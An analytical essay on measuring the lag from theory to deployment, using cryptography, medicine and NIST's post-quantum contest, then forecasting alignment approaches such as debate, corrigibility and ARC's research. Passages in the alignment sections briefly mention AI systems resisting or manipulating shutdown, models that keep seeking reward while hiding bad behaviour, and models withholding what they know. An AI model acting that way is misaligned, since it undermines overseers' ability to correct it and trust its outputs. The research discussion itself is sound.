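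Newer theories appear to reach default use faster, but the comparison leaves out slow theories of the same age that have not reached it yet. The lag from first idea was 32 and 62 years for the two codes from 1960, 29 years for lattice-based key exchange and 16 years for polar codes. A theory that began in 2006 could have a lag of at most 20 years by 2026.

### Reporting a lag

A reader can check a lag only if the author gives all nine intervals and the dates used to calculate them. Below is an example for lattice-based key exchange.

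| Start | First product (2022) | Standard (2024) | Default use (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First idea (1996) | 26 years | 28 years | 29 years |
| Correct definition (2005) | 17 years | 19 years | 20 years |
| Efficient construction (2015) | 7 years | 9 years | 10 years |

The sentence that goes with it should name both dates and give the range: "Lattice-based key exchange took 20 years to go from Regev's statement of the learning-with-errors problem in 2005 to more than half of human web traffic on Cloudflare's network in October 2025; other start and end dates give 7 to 29 years." It should also name the market, because a different one could move the end date by a year or more. If one date is seriously disputed, a second sentence should give the alternative. Here, counting NTRU as the efficient construction would change the bottom row to 26, 28 and 29 years.

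An unfinished theory needs the same treatment, with its current age in place of the missing lag. For differential privacy, a fair summary would be: "Differential privacy took 2 years to go from its 2006 definition to its first product, OnTheMap, in September 2008, or 31 years counting from Dalenius's 1977 paper. In October 2026, 20 years after the definition, it had no standard and was not in default use." Quoting only the 2-year lag would make it the fastest of the nine theories.

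## Counting the theories that were never deployed

All nine theories dated above have reached a first product. People who compile such lists tend to pick theories they have heard of, and they have usually heard of them because somebody uses them. Because the list includes no failures, it can't show how likely a theory is to reach a product.

A list of successes is also a poor guide to speed. Suppose fields A and B each produced 100 theories in 1980, and companies deployed 50 of field A's and 5 of field B's, all in 1995. The lag calculated from the list is 15 years for both fields. But field B's other 95 theories were still unused in 2026, so its typical theory has a lag of more than 46 years, if it ever reaches users.

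### Survivorship bias, censored cases and right truncation

Survivorship bias is the error of measuring only the theories that people deployed. Mansfield's executives could name only innovations that their firms had introduced, and Gross and colleagues chose only technologies that had succeeded. A larger sample chosen the same way would have the same bias, because it would still exclude every failure.

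A censored case is a theory that nobody has deployed when observation stops. Its full lag is unknown but is at least the theory's age at that point. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, had gone 41 years without reaching default use by 2026. Censored cases are useful data, so it is a mistake to drop them. It is also a mistake to record a theory's current age as its full lag, as Gross and colleagues did with LED lights.

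Right truncation occurs when researchers collect only the theories that reached the end event before a cut-off date. The sample misses slow theories with a recent start, which makes recent lags look short. Researchers know that a censored case exists, but they don't know how many theories truncation has removed.

| Problem | What the data set contains | Would waiting longer solve it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
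| Survivorship bias | Only successes | No, because failures never enter the list | A forward cohort: a list of theories fixed at their start |
| Censored cases | Every theory, some with only a minimum lag | Partly, as more theories reach the end event | A survival curve, which uses the minimum lags |
| Right truncation | Only theories that finished before the cut-off | Yes, if the start dates stay the same | Include only theories old enough for slow ones to have finished, or track down the unfinished ones |

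### A backward study and a forward study of medicine

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and Ioannidis, working with different colleagues, have traced medical research both forward and backward. Their 2008 paper, *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions*, traces backward from successes to their origins. They began with 32 treatments that were claimed to be effective in studies published between 1990 and 2004 and cited at least 1,000 times. For each treatment, they found the earliest publication or patent on how to prepare, isolate or synthesise it.

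Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found a median lag of 24 years from first description to the earliest highly cited study, and the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years. When they started from the first description of any similar drug, the median rose to 27 years. The surgeon David Gorski quotes these results on Science-Based Medicine, a medical blog.

Citation counts were a questionable test of importance. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a post on a research ethics blog, objects that they favour treatments for common or prominent diseases. The list left out bone marrow transplants, recombinant proteins, gene tests and the important antibody treatments for cancer, so it missed many successes as well as all the failures.

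Later studies wholly or partly refuted the claims for some treatments on the list. Those treatments had a median lag of 44 years, compared with 17 for the rest, so including them raises the overall median to 24 years. Vitamin E, for instance, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s claimed that it greatly improved survival.

The lag's start date also changed in press coverage. *Drugs Move Slowly through Development Pipeline*, a Scientific American podcast by Hopkin, reported that it takes "an average of 24 years" from the first finding that a compound might be useful to the first publication showing that it works. But the study behind that figure counted from the first description of the compound, which may come long before anybody suspects a medical use.

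The earlier study followed papers forward from publication. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) searched six leading journals for papers from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new treatment or a way to prevent disease. They found 101 and checked what had become of each by October 2002.

| Stage reached by October 2002 | Number of papers | Share of the 101 |
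|---|---|---|
| Clear promise published | 101 | 100% |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% |
| Extensive use | 1 | 1% |

The cohort gives a success rate, which the 2008 study could not. With 5 successes out of 101, the true rate of licensing is plausibly between about 2% and 11%. The success rate also depends heavily on the end event, falling from 19% for a favourable trial to 1% for extensive use.

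The licensing rate among the 101 papers has probably risen less since 2002 than the 2008 study's median lag of 24 years would imply. The researchers had followed the papers for 19 to 23 years, so if the same lags applied, fewer than half of the eventual successes would have arrived by 2002, and the final total would be more than 10. But the 2008 study measured lags from the first description of a compound, and a paper that promises a treatment often comes well after that. In the 2003 study, a technology with no published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to have one later.

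A forward cohort can also show what distinguishes successes from failures. When an author of the original paper worked in industry, the finding reached human trials about eight times as fast (plausible range 3 to 19 times). A list of successes alone could not show whether the failures had industry authors just as often. Ioannidis suggests in *Materializing research promises* that companies mostly develop research they have been involved in from the start.

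Failure to reach patients does not always mean the evidence was weak. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, cites a review of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals, in which those that went on to human trials had not performed noticeably better in animals than those that didn't. But he also argues that many of the promises from around 1980 may have been premature, because researchers underestimated how complex common diseases are. If so, most of the 74 findings without a randomised trial were never close to being useful.

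### A survival curve worked by hand

A survival curve gives the estimated share of theories still undeployed at each age. The standard way to calculate one is the Kaplan–Meier method, published in 1958. It counts censored theories up to the age at which observation stopped.

In a hypothetical sample of ten theories, companies deploy four, at 5, 10, 15 and 20 years. Three others are still undeployed when observation stops at 8, 12 and 16 years, and the last three are undeployed at 40. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates a curve showing the share of theories still undeployed over time. At each deployment, it divides the number of theories under observation that remain undeployed by the number under observation just before, then multiplies the curve by that fraction.

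| Age | Event | Under observation just before | Fraction remaining | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One deployment | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 8 | Observation of one theory stops | 9 | | 0.90 |
| 10 | One deployment | 8 | 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 12 | Observation of one theory stops | 7 | | 0.79 |
| 15 | One deployment | 6 | 5/6 | 0.66 |
| 16 | Observation of one theory stops | 5 | | 0.66 |
| 20 | One deployment | 4 | 3/4 | 0.49 |
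| 40 | Observation of three theories stops | 3 | | 0.49 |

The four successes alone have a median lag of 12.5 years. The median on the survival curve is 20 years, the age at which the share of theories still undeployed falls to half or less. About half are still undeployed at 40 years.

The change is larger for early deployment. Two of the four successes took 10 years or less, so the successes alone suggest a 50% chance of deployment within 10 years. The survival curve gives 21%. Dividing the two early successes by all ten theories gives 20%, but this assumes that the theory last seen at 8 years was still undeployed at 10.

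With only ten theories, the estimate is very uncertain. The last value of the curve has a standard error of about 19 percentage points, and the median depends on the curve falling just below 0.50 at the final deployment. If observation of the last theory deployed had stopped at 20 years without a deployment, the curve would have stayed at 0.66 and there would be no median.

The same method can restore the three unfinished theories to the medians for the nine theories from cryptography, privacy and coding. The table compares lags to default use, with observation ending in 2026.

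| Start event | Median of the six theories in default use | Kaplan–Meier median of all nine |
|---|---|---|
| First idea | 35.5 years | 41 years |
| Correct definition | 33.5 years | 35 years |
| Efficient construction | 25 years | 26 years |

The correction changes the median lag most when the lag is measured from the first idea, because the three unfinished theories had already been waiting 41 to 49 years since that date. They had been waiting only 13 to 20 years since an efficient construction, which isn't long enough to change that median much. The correction deals only with censored cases, and all nine theories have a first product, so the corrected medians still leave out theories that never reached one.

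### Why recent lags look short

Right truncation can make a field appear to speed up when nothing has changed. Suppose researchers publish one theory a year from 1986 to 2025, and each is equally likely to have a lag of 10 or 30 years, so the true mean is 20 years. A sample of only the theories deployed by the end of 2026 would contain, on average, 15.5 with a lag of 10 years (half of the 31 published by 2016) and 5.5 with a lag of 30 (half of the 11 published by 1996). Their mean lag is (15.5 × 10 + 5.5 × 30) / 21, or about 15.2 years.

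The effect is stronger when the data are sorted by start date. Deployed theories that began between 1986 and 1996 have a mean lag of 20 years, while those that began between 1997 and 2016 have a mean lag of 10. A chart of these lags would show them halving within a generation, because none of the slow theories from the later period has been deployed yet.

One remedy is to include only theories that began by 1996, since even the slow ones have had time to reach deployment. That gives the right mean lag of 20 years but discards 29 of the 40 theories, including all the recent ones. It also requires knowing how long the slowest theories take, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

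Choosing theories by the year of deployment is not a reliable remedy either, because it makes a growing field look faster than it is. If the theories deployed in 2026 began in equal numbers in 1996 and 2016, their mean lag is 20 years. But if the field had started four times as many theories in 2016 as in 1996, there would be four 10-year lags for every 30-year lag, and the mean would be 14 years.

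Hong Kong's universities provide a real case of a capped window. For the 2020 Research Assessment Exercise, they had to submit case studies of research that had benefited people outside academia. They submitted 345, according to Times Higher Education's *How the University Grants Committee is building faith in research*. Phipps, in *17 years from research to impact*, summarises an analysis of the 264 that expert panels gave one of the top two ratings. The average lag from research to impact ranged from 7 years in planning and surveying to 19 in clinical dentistry.

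Phipps averaged the four health subjects and got 14 years, which he described as close to medicine's 17. But the analysis covered only lags that fitted an "allowable time window". Lingnan University's *Research Assessment Exercise 2026* sets out the rules for the 2026 exercise, which allow research from January 2006 onwards and benefits from October 2019 to September 2025. The longest possible lag is therefore 13 years and 9 months for a benefit at the start of October 2019, and 19 years and 9 months for one at the end of September 2025. Research finished in 2005 that first helped anyone in 2021 is ineligible, although its lag is 16 years.

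If the 2020 window was about as long, dentistry's average was within a year of the longest possible lag. For an average to be that high, nearly every case must go back to the start of the window, which suggests that the true lags were longer. The average is based on few cases, since 264 case studies across 41 subjects is about six per subject. Without dentistry, the average for the health subjects falls from 14 years to 12.4.

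British universities face a similar limit. Case studies for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research quality, could cover research since January 2000 and benefits from August 2013 to July 2020, according to a glossary from St Mary's University (2019). Stevenson, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies*, analysed more than 6,000 of them and found an average of about ten years from the start of the research to the end of the impact. Research in medicine, science and engineering took about three years longer than research in the social sciences, arts and humanities. The order of the fields may be reliable, but the date limits probably shrink the difference because they exclude more cases from the slower fields.

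A window of about 20 years would exclude most of the theories discussed above. Of the six in default use, only polar codes reached that stage within 20 years of their first idea. An assessment with this window would report one case with a lag of 16 years, while the median lag for all six is 35.5 years.

### Theories that are no longer waiting

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that a theory has the same prospects after observation stops as other theories of the same age that are still under observation. That is reasonable if observation stopped only because the study ended, but wrong if somebody refuted the theory or replaced it with a better one. Dalenius's standard for disclosure, for example, was no longer a candidate for deployment after 2006, when Dwork proved that no useful database can meet it.

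Statisticians call such an event a competing risk, because it prevents the event they are measuring. Suppose that researchers had refuted the three theories in the ten-theory example at 8, 12 and 16 years, instead of losing track of them. Treating the refutations as censored cases gives the same survival curve as before, and therefore a 51% chance of deployment by year 40. But only four of the ten theories reached users, and the three refuted ones never will, so the correct figure is 40%.

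The correct calculation counts a theory as waiting only until someone deploys or refutes it. At each age when companies deploy theories, the calculation multiplies the share of theories still waiting by the fraction of those deployed at that age.

| Age | Share still waiting | Fraction deployed | Added to the chance of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1/10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 0.10 |
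| 15 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 0.10 |

By year 40, 40% of the theories have been deployed, 30% have been refuted and 30% are still waiting. Treating refuted theories as censored usually gives a higher chance of deployment than this method, and never a lower one.

Replacement is harder to date than refutation, since researchers rarely announce that they have given up on a theory. A rule such as "no new work for ten years" would be consistent, but it could count theories as abandoned too early. LDPC codes, for example, took 36 years to get from first idea to efficient construction.

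A second approach is to assume that some theories will never reach users, without saying which. Medical statisticians use the same idea, known as a cure model, for diseases in which some patients never relapse. If p is the share of theories that never reach deployment, and S₀(t) is the survival curve for the rest, the curve for all theories is S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S₀(t). As t grows, S₀(t) falls to zero and S(t) levels off at p.

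In the original ten-theory example, the curve stays at 0.49 from year 20 to year 40. If it never falls further, 49% of the theories will never reach users. The other 51% would have a median lag of 15 years, because 42% of them reach deployment by year 10 and 68% by year 15. Counting only the successes gave a lag of 12.5 years and left out the chance that a theory is never deployed.

The weakness of this model is that a theory that never reaches users looks the same as a very slow one. The flat part of the curve depends on three theories, and all of them might reach users in year 60. Assuming that they never will is justified only after a period without deployments that is long compared with the slowest known successes. LDPC codes took 45 years to go from first idea to first product, so 20 years without deployments would be weak evidence for that assumption in coding theory.

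### NIST's post-quantum candidates as a forward cohort

Forward cohorts are rare for mathematical theories because complete lists of entrants seldom exist. NIST created such a list when it invited cryptographers to propose encryption and signature schemes that a quantum computer could not break. It started the first round in December 2017 with 69 candidates, so the list was fixed before anybody knew which would succeed.

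| Date | Stage | Candidates | Share of the 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Entered the first round | 69 | 100% |
| January 2019 | Chosen for the second round | 26 | 38% |
| July 2020 | Chosen for the third round, as finalists or alternates | 15 | 22% |
| August 2024 | Published as standards | 3 | 4% |

NIST had also selected at least one more scheme, Falcon, whose standard was still a draft in May 2026, so the final share will be a little higher.

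*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, by Bernstein, documents refutations in this cohort and compares how often schemes failed in different groups of candidates. Bernstein, a cryptographer, had submitted schemes of his own, so he was not a neutral observer. He counted a scheme as broken if its smallest version is known to be easier to break than AES-128, a widely used cipher. In a post announcing the paper, Bernstein (2023) reported that 48% of the 69 schemes were broken by then, as were 25% of those that had survived the first round. Those percentages are consistent with 21 schemes broken during the first round, 12 broken later and 36 still unbroken.

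These figures provide a real test of the competing-risks correction. Three of the 69 candidates became standards, or 4.3%. Treating the 33 broken schemes as censored would reduce the denominator to 36 and give 8.3%, nearly twice as much. The 8.3% figure is correct only if none of the three standards is among the 33 and nobody broke another candidate between Bernstein's count and August 2024.

Bernstein's definition also counts a scheme as broken if its smallest version is too weak, even though the scheme may still be safe with longer keys. Counting only the schemes that no longer have a secure version would give a lower share of broken schemes.

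Bernstein found that 36% of the schemes NIST picked for the second round had been broken by the time of his post, compared with 25% of all the schemes that were unbroken at the end of the first round. One possible reason is that cryptographers kept attacking the schemes still in the contest and lost interest in the others. If so, some schemes remain unbroken only because few people tried to break them.

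No whole number out of 26 gives the 36%, perhaps because some teams merged their schemes between rounds and Bernstein counted the original submissions. NIST's later contest for additional signature schemes has at least one such merger. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 schemes in the second round, including Mirath, which combines the entrants MIRA and MiRitH. If Mirath becomes a standard, it could count as one success or two.

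The 69 candidates may not count as 69 separate theories, because most of them belong to about five families, each based on one type of mathematical problem: lattices, error-correcting codes, systems of equations in many variables, hash functions and maps between elliptic curves. The three standards come from lattices and hash functions, so the success rate is 4% by candidate but two out of five by family. The rate by family is more relevant to a forecast about a whole approach, though five cases are too few to say much, and the 4% is more relevant to a forecast about one scheme.

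A contest can have a low success rate even if most entrants were workable. NIST wanted a small set of standards, and most firms would rather support a few schemes than dozens, so a sound candidate could lose because another was faster or better understood. The 5% licensing rate in the 2003 medical cohort has a different cause, since nearly three-quarters of those findings never had a randomised trial.

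The record of failures also keeps changing after the winners are announced. A blog post by the security company Keyfactor (2026) reported that a July 2026 preprint described a faster way to solve the problem behind SQIsign, one of the 14 signature schemes. The consequences for SQIsign were still unsettled, and the post described a series of other claimed and confirmed attacks that summer. An unbroken scheme is a censored case, because observation stops before anyone can know whether it will be broken.

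### Ideas that never became proposals

A cohort includes only the failures that happen after it starts. To enter NIST's contest, a scheme had to meet minimum acceptance criteria and submission requirements. This excluded cryptographers who had a promising mathematical problem but no complete scheme, and those whose schemes failed before the deadline. The count of 69 candidates therefore omits these earlier attempts, which nobody recorded.

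The medical cohort has the same gap. Its 101 papers all came from six of the most selective journals, and their authors had clearly promised a treatment. The cohort therefore left out findings that no leading journal would publish and findings whose uses their authors did not foresee.

Other researchers have started their cohorts at different points and got different results. *Animal to human translation*, a review of how well animal research predicts results in people, describes two such cohorts. In one, researchers followed highly cited animal studies and found that about a third led to randomised trials. In the other, researchers followed 51 requests for ethical approval of animal experiments, which come before there is any result to publish, and found that very little had reached patients. The second cohort was followed for only ten years, which the review considers rather short, so part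 of the difference may be due to censoring.

The count for a single cohort can vary. For the 2003 cohort, the same review reports 16 findings tested in clinical trials, 12 of them successfully, while the original abstract reports 27 tested, 19 of them successfully. The review describes the findings as based on animal data, so it may have counted only that part of the cohort.

If every success has to pass through the proposal stage, the success rate for ideas can't be higher than the rate for complete proposals. If one idea in ten leads to a complete proposal, and 3 proposals in 69 become standards, then about 0.4% of ideas become standards. The one-in-ten figure is invented, because nobody has a list of the ideas that cryptographers abandoned.

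Measuring from the proposal stage also shortens the lag. NIST published its three standards 6 years and 8 months after the contest began, but one of them covers lattice-based key exchange, which took 28 years to go from first idea to standard.

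## Using a measured lag to forecast alignment theory

A forecaster takes the time earlier theories needed to get from one event to another and adds it to the date when a new theory reached the first event. This works only if the start and end events are the same for the new theory as for the old ones.

Breaking this matching rule can move a forecast by decades. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They suggested having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, because refuting a lie may be easier than defending one. The table below gives forecasts of when debate will be deployed, based on the median lags of the nine theories from cryptography, privacy and coding.

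| Lag taken from the nine theories | Where debate's clock starts | Forecast | Do the starts match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient construction to first product, 9 years | 2018, its first idea | 2027 | No |
| First idea to first product, 26 years | 2018, its first idea | 2044 | Yes |
| First idea to default use, 41 years | 2018, its first idea | 2059 | Yes |
| First idea to default use, 41 years | 2026, for want of an agreed definition | 2067 | No |

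The first row uses a lag that starts from a working method but applies it to a proposal. The last row uses a lag that includes the years before a definition but doesn't count the years already spent on debate.

Sometimes the new theory has not yet reached the start event. If the old lags run from a correct definition and alignment theory has no agreed definition, the forecaster has to add the time it will take to reach one. Four of the nine theories had a definition in the same year as the first idea, and the others took 2, 6, 9, 29 and 31 years. All nine eventually reached a definition, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that a field never agrees on one.

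MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) suggests that this early stage is the hard one. Philosophers argued for centuries about how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others formulated the question mathematically, and engineers used their work to write software that infers causes from data in seconds. The essay concludes that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out.

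The nine theories give this mixed support. Five of them had a gap between idea and definition. For fully homomorphic encryption (31 years against 12) and differential privacy (29 against 2), that gap was longer than the time from definition to first product. For the other three, it was shorter. Differential privacy is probably the closest parallel to alignment, since it began with an everyday word that people had to make precise, but it is only one case.

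### Whether the clock has started

An AI system is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down. In 2015 Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong listed requirements for such a system, including that it should not stop people from pressing its shutdown button or manipulate them into pressing it. They examined several ways of writing an agent's goals, found none that met all the requirements, and left the problem open.

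Some researchers think a correct definition of corrigibility is now within reach. In 2025 Aran Nayebi published a design that ranks separate goals, with deference to humans first, and proved guarantees for agents that act over many steps with incomplete information. But others use the word differently. ARC describes corrigibility as deferring to the user's future self, and treats it as one possible answer to the question of what an AI system should be aligned to, a question its researchers have spent very little time on recently. A proof about a shutdown button doesn't answer that broader question, so it is safer to treat the 2015 paper as a first idea than as a correct definition.

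Logical induction comes closer to having a settled definition. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, has a section on logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has worked out whether they are true. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a criterion that treats these probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. They also proved that an algorithm can meet this criterion and that many other desirable properties follow from it.

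One objection is that the guarantee concerns the long run, so it ensures little about any one statement by a given date. Another is that the algorithm is far too slow to use. ARC still explains its notion of subjective probability informally, as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. An earlier case also gives reason for caution. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* notes that some very sophisticated thinkers believed Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for prediction, had solved the problem of learning from experience. It fell short for fairly subtle reasons.

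Even if the 2016 criterion is correct, it defines good reasoning, not alignment. That makes 2016 a possible start date for a theory of reasoning, but a programme that also needs a definition of alignment does not yet have that definition.

The idea's start date is uncertain too. The lag from idea to definition is 49 years if we count from 1967, when the philosopher Ian Hacking wrote about how people can be uncertain of logical truths, and a year or two if we count from MIRI's agenda.

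For debate, the answer depends on what the definition has to cover. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, with perfect players, a judge with limited computing time could settle much harder questions than it could alone. This is a precise property of a game, but people who want to deploy debate need a property of trained systems.

Irving now leads research at Resolution, a nonprofit that members of UK AISI's alignment team founded with Timaeus, a research group that applies learning theory to alignment. Clark (2026) reported its launch in *Import AI 461* under its first name, Sequent. Resolution's researchers want an asymptotic guarantee that training converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour, given enough time and data. They acknowledge that no such guarantee exists for neural networks and do not aim to prove one. They hope to prove guarantees that hold under assumptions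 about training, then bring practice as close to those assumptions as they can. They also point out that debate would be useless if practical training couldn't reach the safe outcomes that exist in theory.

A critic goes further in the comments on *PSA*, a June 2026 post arguing that very few people work directly on aligning superintelligent systems. The critic thinks debate clearly can't scale indefinitely and only produces a training signal, which isn't enough for alignment without dubious assumptions. On this view, the 2018 result defined something useful, but not the property that matters for alignment.

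ARC's programme is the newest of the four. ARC's earlier work was on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows when its outputs don't show it. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a model trained to predict camera footage to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model might predict normal footage even though it has in some sense registered the burglary. The visitor found the idea philosophically sensible but struggled to turn it into experiments on current models.

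ARC has since organised its work around the matching sampling principle. This is a conjecture that, for any type of network and any degree of precision, some "mechanistic" method can estimate the average behaviour of randomly chosen networks of that type at least as well as running them on random inputs. ARC already has a method that beats sampling for one simple type of network with random weights, but its researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of the structure that training adds to a network.

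*Low probability estimation*, a talk by an ARC researcher, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. In its account of its research, ARC admits that it uses the word "mechanistic" without a clear definition. ARC also says that nobody has managed to state mechanistic anomaly detection, a proposed way to catch a model that does well for the wrong reasons, as a well-defined conjecture. The principle was about a year old when ARC wrote this, although it grew out of older ideas. 2025 is therefore a reasonable date for the first idea, but the programme's definition is still unfinished by its researchers' own account.

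### The chance of deployment in the next five years

A survival curve can give the probability that a theory of a given age will be deployed within a given period. In the earlier example of ten hypothetical theories, companies deployed one at each of the ages 5, 10, 15 and 20. Eight theories were under observation just before the deployment at age 10, so a theory that is still undeployed after age 5 has a 1 in 8 chance of deployment in the next five years. The last column repeats the calculation using only the four deployed theories.

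| Age of an undeployed theory | Chance within five years, from the survival curve | Chance within five years, from the successes alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 8, or 12.5% | 1 in 3, or 33% |
| 10 | 1 in 6, or 17% | 1 in 2, or 50% |
| 15 | 1 in 4, or 25% | 1 in 1, or 100% |

The 100% result shows that the method fails. It makes deployment by age 20 certain for any theory that has waited 15 years, but only because the list leaves out every theory that companies never deployed. The method can't produce an estimate for a theory aged 21, because the list contains no such case.

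The survival curve has weaknesses too. Each of its percentages is based on a single deployment, and one success in four cases is compatible with a true chance between about 1% and 81%. The estimated chance of deployment rises with age only because the invented deployments are evenly spaced while the number of theories under observation shrinks. Real theories may become less likely to reach users as they age, as happened with the medical findings that had no human study after 10 to 12 years.

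The table below applies the same curve to the four alignment theories to show how the choice of dates affects a forecast. The results aren't real estimates for any of them.

| Theory | Start, if its definition counts as settled | Age in 2026 | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2015 | 11 | 17% |
| Logical induction | 2016 | 10 | 17% |
| Debate | 2018 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Matching sampling principle | 2025 | 1 | 10% |

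These figures depend on the chosen start date. In 2010, Armstrong wrote about making an agent indifferent to shutdown. Dating corrigibility from then makes the theory 16 years old and raises its chance from 17% to 25%. Dating it from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 makes it 25 years old and lowers the chance to 0%, because none of the ten theories reached users between ages 20 and 40.

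If the definition isn't settled, the chance of deployment within five years is zero on this curve, because none of the ten theories reached users before age 5. Over ten years, the forecaster also has to guess when the definition will be settled. Suppose researchers have an even chance of agreeing on one within five years. If they do, the theory will be between 5 and 10 years old at the end of the decade. Theories of that age have a 10% chance of having reached users, so the chance for this one is 0.5 × 10%, or 5%. A theory whose definition is settled today has a 21% chance over the same ten years.

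### Learning from human preferences as a precedent

Learning from human preferences is an alignment method that has already reached users. People rate or compare an AI system's outputs, and developers train the system to produce outputs that people would rate highly. Resolution calls this method today's primary alignment technique, and optimists may be tempted to use its lag to forecast how long alignment theory will take to reach deployment.

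| Event | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First idea | 2008 | Knox and Stone trained a computer agent with a person's live feedback |
| Correct definition | None | |
| Efficient construction | 2017 | Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of short clips |
| First product | 2022 | OpenAI made models trained this way the default for its paying developers, then released ChatGPT |

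The lag to the first product is 14 years measured from 2008, or 5 years measured from 2017. Both are within the ranges for the nine theories, which took 12 to 45 years to reach a first product from the first idea and 2 to 15 years from an efficient construction.

The method is weak evidence about alignment theory because it skipped the stage where that theory is stuck, which is defining alignment. Developers could check whether people preferred the new outputs and release the model if they did. That check can't provide a guarantee about situations nobody has tested.

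The end event is also different. The technique that reached users had no theorem behind it, so there is no date on which a guarantee was deployed. In his 2026 essay *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that training against bad behaviour may produce models that still seek reward and just try harder to avoid a penalty. If he is right, widespread use of this technique is little evidence of how long it would take to deploy a method that rules out such behaviour.

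The measured lag is better evidence about a later stage, the adoption of a method that already works. Five years is a plausible time for AI developers to adopt such a method if it makes their products more useful. Adoption could take longer if the method made their products slower or more expensive.

### How each side chooses its precedents

The median lag for the nine theories is 9 years from a working method to a first product, and 41 years from the first idea to default use. People who want to fund theory can use the first measure to make the wait look acceptable, and people who think theory is hopeless can use the second. Both are legitimate lags, but few writers on alignment say which they mean.

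MIRI's essays argued that theorists can do preparatory work well in advance. *MIRI's Approach*, which Soares published in July 2015, asks what people still couldn't do even with unlimited computing power. His example is programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write that program, because nobody knows how to build a model of the world in which the computer can reliably find the carbon atoms, even after it learns new physics. Soares thinks a problem isn't ready for engineers if people can't solve it even in principle.

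Soares uses chess as his precedent. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described how a computer could play, although Shannon thought the question "perhaps of no practical importance". Soares counts 46 years from that paper to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion.

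The 46-year lag runs from the 1950 paper to 1996, when Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov but lost the match. If the lag ends with Deep Blue's victory in the 1997 rematch, it is 47 years. If it ends with the first product, it is only 27 years, since shops were selling a chess computer by 1977. An earlier start date lengthens the lag. In 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that could play a simple endgame, 85 years before Deep Blue won the rematch.

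A strict reader could also object that the lag has not ended. Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfectly by examining every line of play, but no computer has done this from the opening position. Deep Blue relied on shortcuts. Soares accepts this, and argues that the purpose of such a theory is to supply concepts, such as the game tree, that engineers can then approximate. That purpose is reasonable, but it makes the end event harder to date. Anyone using chess as a precedent must decide whether borrowing a concept counts as deployment or whether the theorem's conditions have to hold.

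*MIRI's Approach* cites two other main precedents, which give very different lags. Alan Turing published his theory of computation in 1936, and the first computer to run a program from its own memory did so in 1948, 12 years later. Pascal and Fermat worked out the basis of probability in 1654, and Kolmogorov put it on firm foundations in 1933, so the lag from first idea to correct definition alone was 279 years. Soares presents this as encouraging, because a concerted effort eventually succeeded after centuries of paradox.

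All three are successes that he traced backward. He claims many people who tried to put foundations under a new field have succeeded, but he doesn't count those who failed, so the precedents can't show how likely MIRI's programme was to succeed. MIRI later became much more pessimistic. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability, and should try to enhance human intelligence instead.

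The doubters also cite precedents. One commenter on *PSA* thinks theoretical alignment is in a slump because it's hard to see how it fits today's language models. The commenter writes that five years earlier, people assumed general AI would require a deep theory of intelligence, which would also show how to steer it. Developers then made rapid progress with computing power, data and trial and error. Others reply that many theorists had long expected language models to scale, and that ARC plans to apply its methods to these models.

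When the argument turned to rockets, one commenter said that people understood them in theory long before building them. Another replied that Chinese inventors built the first rockets by trial and error, and that Britain burned Copenhagen with about 300 rockets in 1807. The two commenters meant different machines by "rocket", so they were disagreeing about dates. If the start is Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation of 1903 and the end is the first successful flight of Germany's V-2 in 1942, theory led practice by 39 years. If the end is the attack on Copenhagen, theory followed practice by 96 years.

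A third commenter accepts that theory without experiments has a poor record, but does not think this is a reason to prefer experiments. On this view, testing an alignment method on a real superintelligence means building the thing that might kill everyone. A long lag is a reason to skip the theory when people can safely test the technology, but it may be a reason to delay the technology when a first failure could be fatal.

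### Years or person-years

A lag measured in years doesn't reflect how many people worked on the theory. LDPC codes took 36 years to go from the first idea to an efficient construction, but few researchers worked on them for much of that time. The lag would look much shorter if it were measured in research effort.

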